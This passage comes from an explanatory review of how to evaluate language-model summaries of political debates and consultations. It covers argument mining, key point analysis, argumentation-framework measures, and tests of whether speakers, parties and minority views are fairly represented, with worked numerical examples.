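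Feger and colleagues then deleted the function words and punctuation, which removed about half of each sentence, including words such as "because" and "therefore" that show someone is giving a reason. One sentence about public transport became "increase routes people transport easily". On unfamiliar datasets, three of the four models did almost as well with the shortened sentences as with the full ones, so they had mostly been relying on topic words. The fourth model, which had extra training in recognising inference, had generalised better with full sentences and lost more from the deletion. Feger and colleagues conclude in their subtitle that such models "learn datasets, not arguments". Part of the problem is that the datasets are labelled using different definitions of an argument. In one of them, labels depended on five cue phrases such as "so" and "but". A model could score 0.96 on that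 dataset, but no model trained on it scored above 0.63 on any other.

The experiment included no large language models. A model that works from written instructions may avoid this fault, because it is not trained on a single dataset whose quirks it can exploit. Still, any tool for mining arguments from political debates should be tested on such debates.

### Grouping repeated reasons into key points

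In a long debate, dozens of people may make A1 in different words. Key point analysis groups these repetitions under one short statement and counts them. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), a team at IBM, introduced the method in *From Arguments to Key Points*. A professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics without seeing any of the arguments, and crowd workers matched about 7,000 short arguments to them. On whether to ban homeschooling, 61 arguments matched the point that children need mainstream schools to develop social skills, and 9 matched the point that those schools teach better. The finished summary is a short list of key points for each side, with the number of matching arguments beside each one.

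The debater's key points covered 72.5% of the arguments. Most of the others were ambiguous because annotators split between several key points or between a key point and none. Agreement on individual matches had a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement comes from how finely people divide reasons. On whether assisted suicide should be a crime, one argument about bodily autonomy matched both a key point about freedom to choose and one about dignity. F1 in the invented debate mentions only freedom, and an analyst might reasonably keep dignity separate or merge the two.

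Later in 2020, *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues) automated the writing of the key points as well, with results comparable to a human expert's, and applied the method to municipal surveys. Later systems either write the key points and then assign arguments to them, or cluster the arguments and then write a key point for each cluster. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) added language models to both kinds of system. It also used a language model to count how many reference key points a list covered and how many distinct points it contained, because a list can achieve high coverage by repeating itself. The model's scores correlated with human scores at up to 0.77 for coverage and 0.85 for redundancy. The human annotators' scores correlated with one another at about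 0.70 and 0.72, so the model did this about as well as a person.

Most of this work used the original IBM arguments, single sentences that crowd workers wrote for the purpose. Gurjar, Goyal and Chandrasekharan (2025) wanted something closer to real disagreement, so they built *ARGCMV* from 2020 discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. It holds 12,262 arguments on 3,131 topics. On average, an argument is ten times as long as in the older dataset and contains 2.8 key points. GPT-4o-mini extracted the key points for each side, and GPT-4o matched them to comments. Two of the researchers checked 300 comments and found most of the matches correct. In a further check of about 130 comments, they judged that the model had missed at least one key point in roughly 16%, which means the reference lists are also incomplete. The two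 often disagreed about which comments had missing points, however (kappa 0.33).

A method that had scored 62 out of 100 on the older dataset scored 49 on ARGCMV. The scores measure how closely the generated key points resemble the reference ones. Most of the method's key points resembled a reference key point (61 for precision), but many reference key points had no close counterpart in its output (41 for recall). Gurjar and colleagues attribute the low recall to the method's design, which suits arguments that make one point each. Gemma-2-9b, a small open model with no training on the task, scored 61. The dataset should be used with caution because Gurjar and colleagues count everything the original poster writes as support for the posted opinion. Posters on a forum for changing minds sometimes concede a point, and the concession would be counted as support for the opinion it weakens.

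The older dataset has worse problems, according to Shi and Cocarascu (2026) in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*. They asked annotators to review its reference key points on three topics alongside key points that Qwen3-235B, an open model, had written without special training. Only 68% of the arguments under a reference key point shared its reasoning, compared with 86% for the model's key points. Annotators could also remove almost half of the reference key points without losing a distinct idea, but only about 5% of the model's. A system that writes better key points than the reference will lose marks for differing from it. Shi and Cocarascu have published a corrected version, but people made it by revising the same model's drafts, so it may favor similar models.

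Removing redundancy from a list of moral arguments can erase distinctions that matter. On compulsory childhood vaccination, an annotator merged "necessary to protect others" into "saves lives". Those are very different reasons to someone who thinks the state may compel people only to prevent harm to others. The level of detail at which an evaluator counts key points affects coverage, so it has to be the same for both sides.

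A list of key points also has no links, so it cannot show that F4 answers A1.

### Building a map of a debate

Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) restore the links in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*. They study debates in the European Parliament, where members discuss a resolution made up of numbered provisions. The maps of the debate and its summary both contain these provisions, which gives them a shared starting point even if they share no wording.

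Each map is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, which consists of arguments, attack and support links between them, and a base score between 0 and 1 for each argument. Some of the arguments are proposals, one for each provision, and the rest come from speeches. Every link runs from a speech argument to a proposal or to another speech argument. Proposals have a base score of 0.5, so that they start out neither supported nor opposed. Speech arguments have a base score of 0.2, which Cunningham and colleagues chose because it gave reasonable results in early trials.

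A rule called DF-QuAD, published in 2016, turns base scores into strengths. It begins with the arguments that have nothing pointing at them, which keep their base scores, and works towards the proposals. For each argument, the strengths s₁, s₂, … of its supporters combine into a single number:

combined support = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

If there are no supporters, the number is 0. The attackers combine in the same way. Further supporters always raise the total, but by less each time, and it cannot exceed 1. The argument then moves up or down from its base score:

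if support is greater: strength = base + (1 − base) × (support − attack)

otherwise: strength = base − base × (attack − support)

In the assisted dying debate, the bill is the only proposal. F1, F2 and F3 support it, A1, A2 and A3 attack it, and F4 attacks A1. Six of the speech arguments have nothing pointing at them and keep a strength of 0.2. F4 weakens A1:

A1 = 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16

support for the bill = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488

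attack on the bill = 1 − 0.84 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4624

strength of the bill = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.4624) = 0.5128

The bill comes out very slightly ahead, because there are three reasons on each side and supporters have answered one of the objections. Summary 1 includes all seven points and the reply, so its map is identical. Summary 2 lacks A2 and A3, which leaves the weakened A1 as the only attack:

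strength of the bill in Summary 2 = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.16) = 0.664

### Five measures for comparing the maps

Cunningham and colleagues define five measures. Two describe one map at a time, so an evaluator has to compute them for both the debate and the summary, then compare the results. The other three compare the maps directly.

| Measure | Formula | Assisted dying debate | Summary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
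| Argument relevance | speech arguments with a path of links to a proposal ÷ all speech arguments | 7/7 | 5/5 |
| Pro-con ratio of a proposal | arguments for it ÷ arguments for or against it | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| D-preferability-consistency | proposals with the same acceptance status in both maps ÷ all proposals | – | 0/1 |
| Balance-consistency | proposals on the same side of 0.5 in both maps ÷ all proposals | – | 1/1 |
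| ε-accuracy, with ε = 0.1 | proposals whose strength differs by no more than ε ÷ all proposals | – | 0/1 |

For the pro-con ratio, an argument counts as for a proposal if the path between them has an even number of attack links, and against it if the number is odd. F4 attacks A1, which attacks the bill, so F4 counts as for the bill. The ratio rises from 0.57 to 0.80 in Summary 2, which reveals missing objections that the statement checks could not detect.

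Acceptance status comes from an older way of reading argument maps, which tests whether an argument can be defended against attacks. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and the set contains a reply to every attack on its members. A d-preferred set is an admissible set that cannot be enlarged without breaking those conditions, and a proposal is accepted if it belongs to at least one such set. In the full debate, A2 and A3 have no reply, so the bill is not accepted. In Summary 2, the only objection is A1, which F4 answers, so the bill and the four arguments for it form an admissible set and the bill is accepted. Summary 2 therefore scores 0 out of 1 on this measure, which reflects its worst fault, keeping only the objection that has a reply.

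Balance-consistency is less useful here. It requires that a proposal with net support in the debate (a strength above 0.5) still have net support in the summary, and likewise for net opposition. Summary 2 passes because the bill's strength is above 0.5 in both maps, though only barely in the first. It fails on ε-accuracy because the two strengths, 0.513 and 0.664, differ by about 0.15.

### Results from the European Parliament

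The data came from three debates held between 2006 and 2008, which contained 511 arguments in total. Before building maps, Cunningham and colleagues measured how well people and models could identify links between arguments. Annotators with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither. Two people labelled each pair and a third settled disagreements. Kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across topics, and overall agreement was 76.6%.

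Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the final labels on 74% of pairs, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with one another. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 68%. A small Llama model that other researchers had trained on eight existing argument datasets matched only 21%, which is worse than picking one of the three labels at random. Feger and colleagues had found the same kind of failure in older models. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues used Haiku to build the maps, even though it had mislabelled almost a third of the test pairs.

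They then had Sonnet and Haiku each summarise the debates, and published full scores for two of the debates. The comparison includes three familiar measures: ROUGE, BERTScore, and an entailment score, which measures how well the source supports the summary's sentences.

| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
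| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Average pro-con ratio (0.53 and 0.50 in the debates) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Balance-consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ε-accuracy (ε = 0.1) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

BERTScore is almost the same for all four summaries, and in the first debate the entailment score is higher for Haiku's. The map measures separate the two models much more clearly. Sonnet kept the average ratio of arguments for and against close to the original in both debates, while Haiku tilted it towards the proposals, especially in the second. In that debate, every provision in Haiku's summary had a strength more than 0.1 away from its original value. Acceptance status never changed, but only because no provision was accepted in any map. When a debate has more than a hundred arguments, some objection to each provision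 will usually go unanswered, so acceptance status may not help to compare summaries of real debates, even if it works on a debate with seven points.

The second debate was about the EU's internal market and globalisation. Provision 15 called on governments to continue the "Better Regulation" programme. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, which means slight net opposition, and 0.89 in Haiku's summary. The map of that summary has three arguments for the provision and one against, that the report might worsen inequality by helping large companies. Sonnet's summary has five for and six against, and the provision's strength is 0.54. Other contested provisions changed in the same way, including four that went from about 0.50 in the debate to about 0.90 in Haiku's summary. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the summaries left out much of the case against the proposals and presented contested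 ones as overwhelmingly supported.

### How far to trust the strength scores

The direction of that finding is believable, because the pro-con ratio also rose in both of Haiku's summaries and readers can check that only one objection to provision 15 remains. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because a strength of 0.89 does not mean 89% support for the provision, and two features of the method would push the scores of debates towards 0.5 and those of summaries away from it.

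One is the way strengths add up. A proposal with 4 supporters and 2 attackers, all of strength 0.2, has a strength of about 0.615. With 20 and 10, its strength is about 0.548, and with 40 and 20 it is about 0.506, because the totals for support and attack are both close to their maximum of 1. So a proposal in a long debate can have a strength near 0.5 even if most speakers favour it. A summary that reduced 40 supporters and 20 attackers to 4 and 2 would keep the same proportions but fail the test of accuracy within 0.1.

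The two maps also follow different rules. In the map of the debate, a speech argument can support or attack only earlier speech arguments, so the links never form a loop. Cunningham and colleagues could not assume such an order in a summary, so they allow loops there. Under DF-QuAD, if two sentences with base scores of 0.2 support each other and nothing attacks them, each keeps strengthening the other until both have a strength of almost 1. A proposal with a base score of 0.5, one such supporter and one objection of strength 0.2 then gets 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.90.

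Exactly that figure recurs for Haiku's summary of the second debate. By contrast, three supporters and one attacker, each with a strength of 0.2, would give provision 15 a strength of 0.644, so most of the rise to 0.89 must come from other sentences that back up the supporters. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many loops their maps contain, but loops would explain the numbers well. Building both maps under the same rule would show how much of the shift is real. Until that is done, the pro-con ratio is the safer of the two measures to quote.

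Another defect of balance-consistency is its strict threshold at 0.5. Provision 15 fails in Sonnet's summary because its strength rose from 0.47 to 0.54, but Provision 10 passes in Haiku's summary even though its strength rose from 0.53 to 1.00. In the assisted dying debate, a summary that dropped only F4 would fail, because the bill's strength would be exactly 0.5, which no longer counts as net support. Summary 2 passes even though it drops two of the three objections. ε-accuracy ranks these cases more sensibly, although someone has to choose ε.

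Giving every speech argument the same base score also ignores how good the arguments are. F3, the observation that people already travel abroad to die, counts for as much as A2 or A3. Cunningham and colleagues repeated the calculation with base scores of 0.15 and 0.25, and Sonnet's summaries still did better than Haiku's. But all the speech arguments had equal scores in each run, so the test doesn't show what would happen if some were stronger than others. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that base scores could reflect how often speakers made an argument. This would account for repetition, as key point analysis does, but an argument that speakers make often may still be a bad one.

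Mining errors affect both maps, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Some of the links for provision 15 look doubtful. For example, the map of Sonnet's summary counts a speaker's attack on state aid as an attack on the Better Regulation programme, which is a different subject. Haiku also drew the maps used to judge its own summaries, though it evidently did not favour them. An evaluator with few summaries to check could draw the links by hand, but experts who agree on three pairs out of four will draw somewhat different maps.

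The evidence is also thin. It consists of two debates, each summarised once by each of two models, and nobody has yet asked readers whether the summaries that score well on these measures seem fairer to them. Cunningham and colleagues list that as future work. (The same group had earlier studied which speakers get left out of such summaries.)

### Checking which arguments survived

All five measures depend only on the shape of the map. If a summary of the assisted dying debate replaced A2 and A3 with two objections that nobody had raised, the bill's strength would still be 0.5128 and the summary would pass every test. Cunningham and colleagues also define precision and recall for individual speech arguments, but they leave matching each argument in the debate to its counterpart in the summary for future work.

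*ARC*, by Elaraby and Litman (2025), does this matching without a map. It starts from arguments that people have marked as important in the source. A language model splits each one into small facts, and a model judge decides whether the summary supports each fact, leaves it out or gets it wrong:

score for one argument = facts the summary supports ÷ all facts in the argument

score for the summary = average of the scores for all the arguments

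For F2, the facts might be that palliative care cannot relieve some suffering and that this happens in a small minority of cases. Summary 2 includes only the first, so F2 scores 0.5. If each of the other points counts as a single fact, F1, F3, F4 and A1 score 1, and A2 and A3 score 0. The average is 0.64 overall, 0.88 for supporters and 0.33 for opponents. The method gives partial credit for a point that has lost its caveat if the model lists the caveat as a separate fact.

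Elaraby and Litman tested ARC on long Canadian legal opinions, in which the argument takes up less than 8% of the text but about two-thirds of a good summary. Human-written summaries scored about 0.98, and the best of eight open models, all small by current standards, scored about 0.72. On 87 summaries that legal experts had rated for coverage, ARC's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' ratings, a modest improvement on the 0.54 for the simplest version of ROUGE. ARC can also be used to identify which arguments a summary omitted and which it misstated. It does not check the links between arguments, so a summary could include both A1 and F4 without mentioning that one is a reply to the other, and lose no marks.

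## Checking that every speaker and minority view is represented

An argument map shows which arguments a summary keeps but not which people made them. Suppose that twenty people spoke in the assisted dying debate, fourteen for the bill and six against, and that each made one point:

| Point | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers who made it | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

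Summary 1 covers all seven points and has passed every test so far. But it names nobody, so a reader can't tell that seven people made F1 and only one made A3, or who that one person was. A version with names could be worse if it credited A1 to only one of the three opponents who raised it, or wrongly reported that a supporter had doubted six-month prognoses. It could make either mistake and still include every argument.

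Misattribution means assigning a statement or position to someone who did not make or hold it. Inclusion bias is the systematic omission of some speakers, groups or sides. A short summary has to leave people out, so evidence of bias has to come from many summaries that omit the same kinds of people, not from one missing speaker.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error, viewpoint distortion, in which a summary presents a speaker's claim as fact. For example, a summary might state that "six-month prognoses are often wrong" without attributing the claim to an opponent. Annotators checked summaries that Llama-3.3-70B had written of 192 conversations between people and a chatbot. They found viewpoint distortion in about 21% of the summaries, and about 30% skipped at least one turn, most often one in the middle. These conversations had only two speakers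 and at most 20 turns, so a model summarizing a parliamentary debate has many more chances to leave out a speaker.

### Rebuilding each speech from the summary

Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, use a toy debate to show that ordinary measures miss these errors. John wants the office to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. They scored four summaries of this debate:

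| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

When computed on the whole text, both ROUGE and BERTScore give an accurate paraphrase a lower score than a summary that swaps two speakers' positions or one that leaves out a third speaker. The last column shows scores from the alternative that Cunningham and colleagues propose. A second language model receives only the summary and a speaker's name, and lists the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributes to that speaker. BERTScore then compares this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech. If the summary swaps John's and Paul's views, neither reconstruction will closely match that speaker's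 own speech. If the summary leaves Ringo out, the second model has nothing to reconstruct, so Ringo's score is zero.

The new column puts the four summaries in a better order, but the paraphrase still scores only 0.06 more than the swap. A score of about 0.5 could therefore mean that the summary reversed a speaker's position or that it reworded the speech freely but accurately. The method is more useful for comparing groups of speakers, as long as the summariser rewords all the groups about equally freely.

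It also detects some misattributions better than others. Swapping John and Paul is easier to detect because it changes most of the words next to each name. But if the summary said that John strongly opposed spending more on doughnuts, the reconstruction would share almost all its words with John's speech. BERTScore might hardly fall, for the same reason that it has trouble with "legal" and "illegal". The toy debate doesn't include this case.

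To check the reconstruction step, Cunningham and colleagues asked three experts to review what the second model, Qwen3-30B, had extracted for 30 speakers. The experts judged 96% of the extractions accurate. The researchers also had four models reconstruct the same 147 speeches. The correlations between the resulting scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.86, so the choice of model makes a modest difference. These checks show that the second model reads summaries correctly, but not how well BERTScore measures the distance between a reconstruction and a speech.

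### When people speak

The main experiment used 50 debates from the European Parliament in 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. The researchers used old debates because they wanted each speech in both its original language and English, and the Parliament later stopped publishing translations of its transcripts. Five models summarised each debate in four ways, using the original-language and English transcripts separately, producing 2,000 summaries. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open ones, Phi-4 and Gemma 3.

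The simplest of the four ways was to give the model the whole transcript and ask for a summary. Another added the instruction "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary". The remaining two worked in stages. In one-level staging, the model condensed each speech into a short record of its issue, position, argument and proposal, with two or three quotations, and then combined the records into a summary. In two-level staging, the model wrote the same records, then summarised all the positions, all the issues, all the arguments and all the proposals separately, and combined these four summaries into one.

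To measure the effect of speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve for each model and method. If x is a speech's place in the debate, from 0 for the start to 1 for the end, then:

logit(score) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂x²

The logit turns a score between 0 and 1 into a number of any size, and reversing it turns the result back into a score. For Claude Sonnet 4 with the whole transcript, the coefficients are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. A speech halfway through has a logit of −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, which corresponds to a score of 0.17. The published coefficients give the following scores for speeches at the start, in the middle and at the end:

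| Model | Whole transcript | One-level staging | Two-level staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

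When given the whole transcript, the Claude models favoured early speakers and the two small models favoured late ones. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 left out many of the people who spoke in the middle. GPT-5 represented speakers most evenly, with only a mild preference for early ones. Earlier research found that language models make less use of material in the middle of a long input. In a debate, this means people are left out of the summary because of when they spoke.

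Asking for equal attention did not significantly change the order effect in any model, and it made GPT-5's summaries represent everyone less well. Their score fell from 0.50 to 0.32 for a speech at the start and from 0.42 to 0.28 for one in the middle, perhaps because mentioning everybody leaves less room for what each person said.

Two-level staging reduced the order effect in all five models, but one-level staging did not, and it made the effect much worse in Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which gave even more of the summary to the last speakers. Two-level staging worked partly by representing later speakers better and early speakers less well. In Claude Sonnet 4's summaries, a speech in the middle gained 0.09 and a speech at the start lost 0.08. In Haiku's, a speech at the start lost 0.09 and one in the middle gained only 0.03, so staging evened out the treatment mainly by representing early speakers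 less well. Anyone who adopts the method should look at the scores themselves as well as the differences between them.

### Language and party

Speakers of less widely used languages also scored lower. Cunningham and colleagues sorted the languages into four levels by the number of Wikipedia articles in each, as a rough guide to how much of the language the models had seen in training. The penalty was clearest in the Claude models, though smaller than the effect of speaking order. Staging gave little or no help. The penalty remained when the model worked from the official English transcript, although the researchers had expected it to disappear. They suggest that the official translations had already lost information, since the Parliament often translates through a third language.

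The measure itself could also produce this result. In both conditions, BERTScore compared an English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, which meant comparing across languages for Estonian speakers but not for English speakers. If the multilingual model behind the score matches English with Estonian less well than English with English, Estonian speakers will score lower even when the summary represents them perfectly, and translating the transcript first would make no difference. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that such models have limits for these languages. Comparing the reconstructions with the English translations as well would help separate the two explanations.

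The researchers found that, after adjusting for speaking order, left-of-centre parties fared better than others in summaries by both Claude models. Phi-4 showed the same lean, but only after staging. Before staging, it left out so many speakers from the middle of the speaking order that no difference between parties could be seen. The researchers plot the estimates for each party group but do not put a number on the gap, so the finding is only about its direction.

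Cunningham and colleagues split BERTScore into recall and precision to find out whether the summaries omitted or distorted what the other parties said. Recall falls when a summary leaves out something a speaker said, and precision falls when it attributes something to a speaker that the speech does not support. The left-of-centre parties scored higher on recall, so more of what their members said reached the summary. Cunningham and colleagues therefore describe the effect as inclusion bias rather than misrepresentation.

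The evidence that summaries omit speakers is stronger than the evidence that they don't distort them. When a summary did not mention a speaker, the researchers set that speaker's precision to 1, which is reasonable because the summary had said nothing false about them. But this inflates the precision score of a party whose members are often left out. BERTScore also handles reversed claims poorly, which makes distortion hard to detect. The omissions may have causes other than politics, because the calculation adjusts for speaking order but not for the speaker's language or the length of the speech. Both could differ between parties, and longer speeches are harder to cover in full.

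*Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes ParliamentRAG, a system that answers questions about debates in the Italian Chamber of Deputies and is designed to include every parliamentary group. For each of the ten groups, it selects the member who seems to know most about the topic, based on profession, education, committee work, speeches and bills. It copies quotations from the transcript by their position in the text, so it cannot misquote anyone. On 15 topics, its answers covered 97% of the groups and every quotation was exact. Google's NotebookLM covered 95% of the groups and 95% of its quotations were exact, but six experts preferred its prose. ParliamentRAG's design guarantees a place only to groups, so a member who disagrees with the rest of their group will usually be left out. The quotations it selects can also be untypical, even though they are exact.

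### Minority opinions in a public consultation

A summary of a consultation with thousands of respondents can't name them all, so we should check whether it includes opinions like theirs. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested this with five questions about policy choices, such as whether to accept more refugees, and five open questions, such as how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote their opinion. Five models then produced 750 summaries from samples of these opinions.

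Six new participants rated each summary, 4,500 people in all. They wrote their own opinion on the question before reading the summary, then rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and how much they would approve of policymakers using it. This lets people with a stake in the question judge whether their views are represented. But the model had not summarised the raters' own opinions, so a low rating can mean either that the summary left out a view or that nobody in the sample had expressed it.

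To score more summaries than people could read, Zhu and colleagues trained a small judge model on these ratings. It receives the question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the ratings that person would give. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge. The trained judge's predictions are too inaccurate to show whether one person feels represented, but their averages over hundreds of opinions can still be informative.

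For the main test of minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, the Trump administration's tariffs and how AI had changed people's lives. They counted participants as the minority if they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than the other participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers had stretched this scale to fit a second task, so its full range equals eight points on the ratings, which ran from 1 to 5. A gap of 0.08 is therefore roughly two-thirds of a rating point, and 0.02 is less than a fifth of a point.

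Zhu and colleagues then extended the test to all ten questions, using a program to pick out opinions that were unlike the rest. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for groups chosen at random, and every model's gap was between 0.031 and 0.040. The gaps may be similar because all the models neglect unusual views, but the judge could also be the cause. If people with unusual opinions generally gave low ratings, the judge may have learned to predict a low rating for any unusual opinion, whatever the summary says. A comparison with random groups can't rule this out. A better test would be to add a sentence about the minority view to a summary and check whether the predicted rating rises.

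Average scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The study's introduction also lists sensitivity to input order among its findings, but the detailed test in its appendix, which used GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B with 500 and 1,000 opinions, showed no consistent pattern.

This result and those from the European Parliament can both be true because the two studies measure different things. If a model overlooks the five-hundredth comment in a consultation, the summary will probably still reflect the writer's opinion, because other people will have made the same point. The parliamentary measure requires the summary to name each speaker, so other speeches can't make up for one that the model overlooks. Summary 1 would score zero on this measure for all twenty speakers because it names none of them. That is a fault only if readers need to know who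 said what.

### Measuring coverage group by group

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, define two measures for summaries of many texts. Both need a label for each text, such as left or right, or for or against. The first, Equal Coverage, tests whether a single summary covers every group's texts to the same degree. A language model splits the summary into simple statements and a program removes repetitions. An entailment model then estimates, for each text and each statement, the probability that the text supports the statement. A group's coverage is the average of these probabilities over all its texts and all the statements. The score is the average distance between each group's coverage and the coverage of all the texts together:

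Equal Coverage = average over groups of |coverage of all texts − coverage of the group|

A score of 0 is the fairest. To apply this to Summary 2, we can treat each of the twenty speeches as a text and assume that it supports a statement with probability 1 if it makes the same point and 0 otherwise. Every supporter made exactly one of the summary's five statements (F1 to F4 and A1), but only three of the six opponents did.

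coverage of supporters = 1/5 = 0.20

coverage of opponents = 3/6 × 1/5 = 0.10

coverage of all speakers = (14 × 0.20 + 6 × 0.10) ÷ 20 = 0.17

Equal Coverage = (0.03 + 0.07) ÷ 2 = 0.05

In Summary 1, each speaker made one of the seven statements, so both groups have a coverage of 1/7 and the score is 0. The measure distinguishes the two summaries correctly, and in Summary 2 coverage is twice as high for supporters as for opponents. The final score of 0.05 makes that gap harder to see because it sounds small. The measure can also give a bad summary a perfect score. If a summary is so vague that no speech supports any of its statements, both groups have a coverage of 0.

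The other measure, Coverage Parity, shows whether a model favours one group across many summaries. It also uses the difference between each text's coverage and the average for its own debate, but it keeps the sign of that difference when averaging over all the texts in a group. In Summary 2, supporters are at +0.03 and opponents at −0.07. Suppose the same model summarised a second debate, with six supporters and fourteen opponents, and made the opposite mistake. Opponents would be at +0.03 there, and their average over both debates would be (6 × −0.07 + 14 × 0.03) ÷ 20 = 0. Supporters would also average 0, so Coverage Parity would be 0, even though each summary has an Equal Coverage of 0.05. If the model had instead covered only half of the opponents in both debates, Coverage Parity would be about 0.04. An evaluator needs both measures, because a model that favours neither group overall can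 still be unfair in every summary.

Li and colleagues applied the measures to thirteen models, the newest from 2024. All thirteen gave too much coverage to left-leaning tweets, but most gave too much to right-leaning news articles. They also favoured tweets that supported a target, such as a politician or a policy, and news articles that opposed a claim. A model that favours the left when summarising one kind of text may therefore not do so with another, so the European Parliament results may not apply to newspapers. On product reviews, the models tended to favour whichever opinion was more common in the input.

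### Equal space or proportional space

Equal Coverage departs from an older standard called proportional representation, which matches a group's share of the summary to its share of the source. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) sets out this option and equal representation, which gives each group the same amount of space, and doesn't recommend either for all purposes. If each statement counts as one unit of space, the two standards lead to opposite judgments of the assisted dying summaries. Supporters would get 50% of the space under equal representation and 70% under proportional representation, because fourteen of the twenty speakers supported the bill.

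| Summary | Supporters' share of statements | Distance from equal space | Distance from proportional space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary 1 | 4/7 = 57% | 7 points | 13 points |
| Summary 2 | 4/5 = 80% | 30 points | 10 points |

Summary 2 is fairer by the proportional standard, although it leaves out two of the three objections. This happens because seven supporters made the same point, which a summary needs to state only once. To give supporters their full 70%, a summary would have to repeat F1 or drop an objection. Li and colleagues reject proportional representation for this reason. They also compared it with Equal Coverage on 25 sets of reviews where the two measures differed on a summary's fairness. Human ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in 8.

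Proportion does matter to a reader who wants to know what most people think. Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, give the example of a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. A summary based only on the satisfied reviews could be accurate in every sentence and still hide the experience of two guests in five. Equal space can mislead in the other direction. If nineteen people had supported the bill and one had opposed it, a summary divided equally between them would suggest an evenly split debate. (This is not quite false balance, since the one opponent might have the better evidence.)

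Thakur and colleagues also found that the standard used to judge answers affects which system looks best. They compared a method that selects reviews in proportion to how common their opinions are with one that selects them for variety. The proportional method led by eight percentage points when model judges assessed whether the answers reflected those proportions, but the two methods were about level when the judges assessed whether the answers mentioned every perspective.

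Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want summaries of public deliberation to preserve minority views and also match the real distribution of preferences. A summary can't do both through the amount of space it gives each view, but it can include every view and state how common each one is. As Li and colleagues point out, a model can write "most" or "a few". Summary 1 could begin by stating that fourteen of the twenty speakers supported the bill, and could add that one opponent raised A3. Each reason would then appear once, and the reader would also know how many people gave it. For most political disputes this is better than either rule about space. Key point analysis puts similar counts beside each point, and in both cases the counts are only as accurate as the program's matching.

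Even correct counts describe only the people who took part. Consultations attract people with time and strong feelings, and Enríquez and colleagues note that officials often receive large numbers of duplicate comments. Twenty speakers in a parliament are not a sample of the public either. A summary should therefore use "fourteen of the twenty speakers" rather than "most people".

Listing every reason also becomes impractical when a thousand people answer an open question. Research on voting offers a rule for deciding which groups must be represented. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) considers n people choosing k representatives. If at least n/k of them approve of the same candidate, the rule requires that at least one person in that group approve of a chosen representative. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) applies a similar idea to statements. It assigns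 each statement on a list to an equal share of the population, and requires that no group of that size have a missing statement that would suit all its members better than their assigned statements suit any of them.

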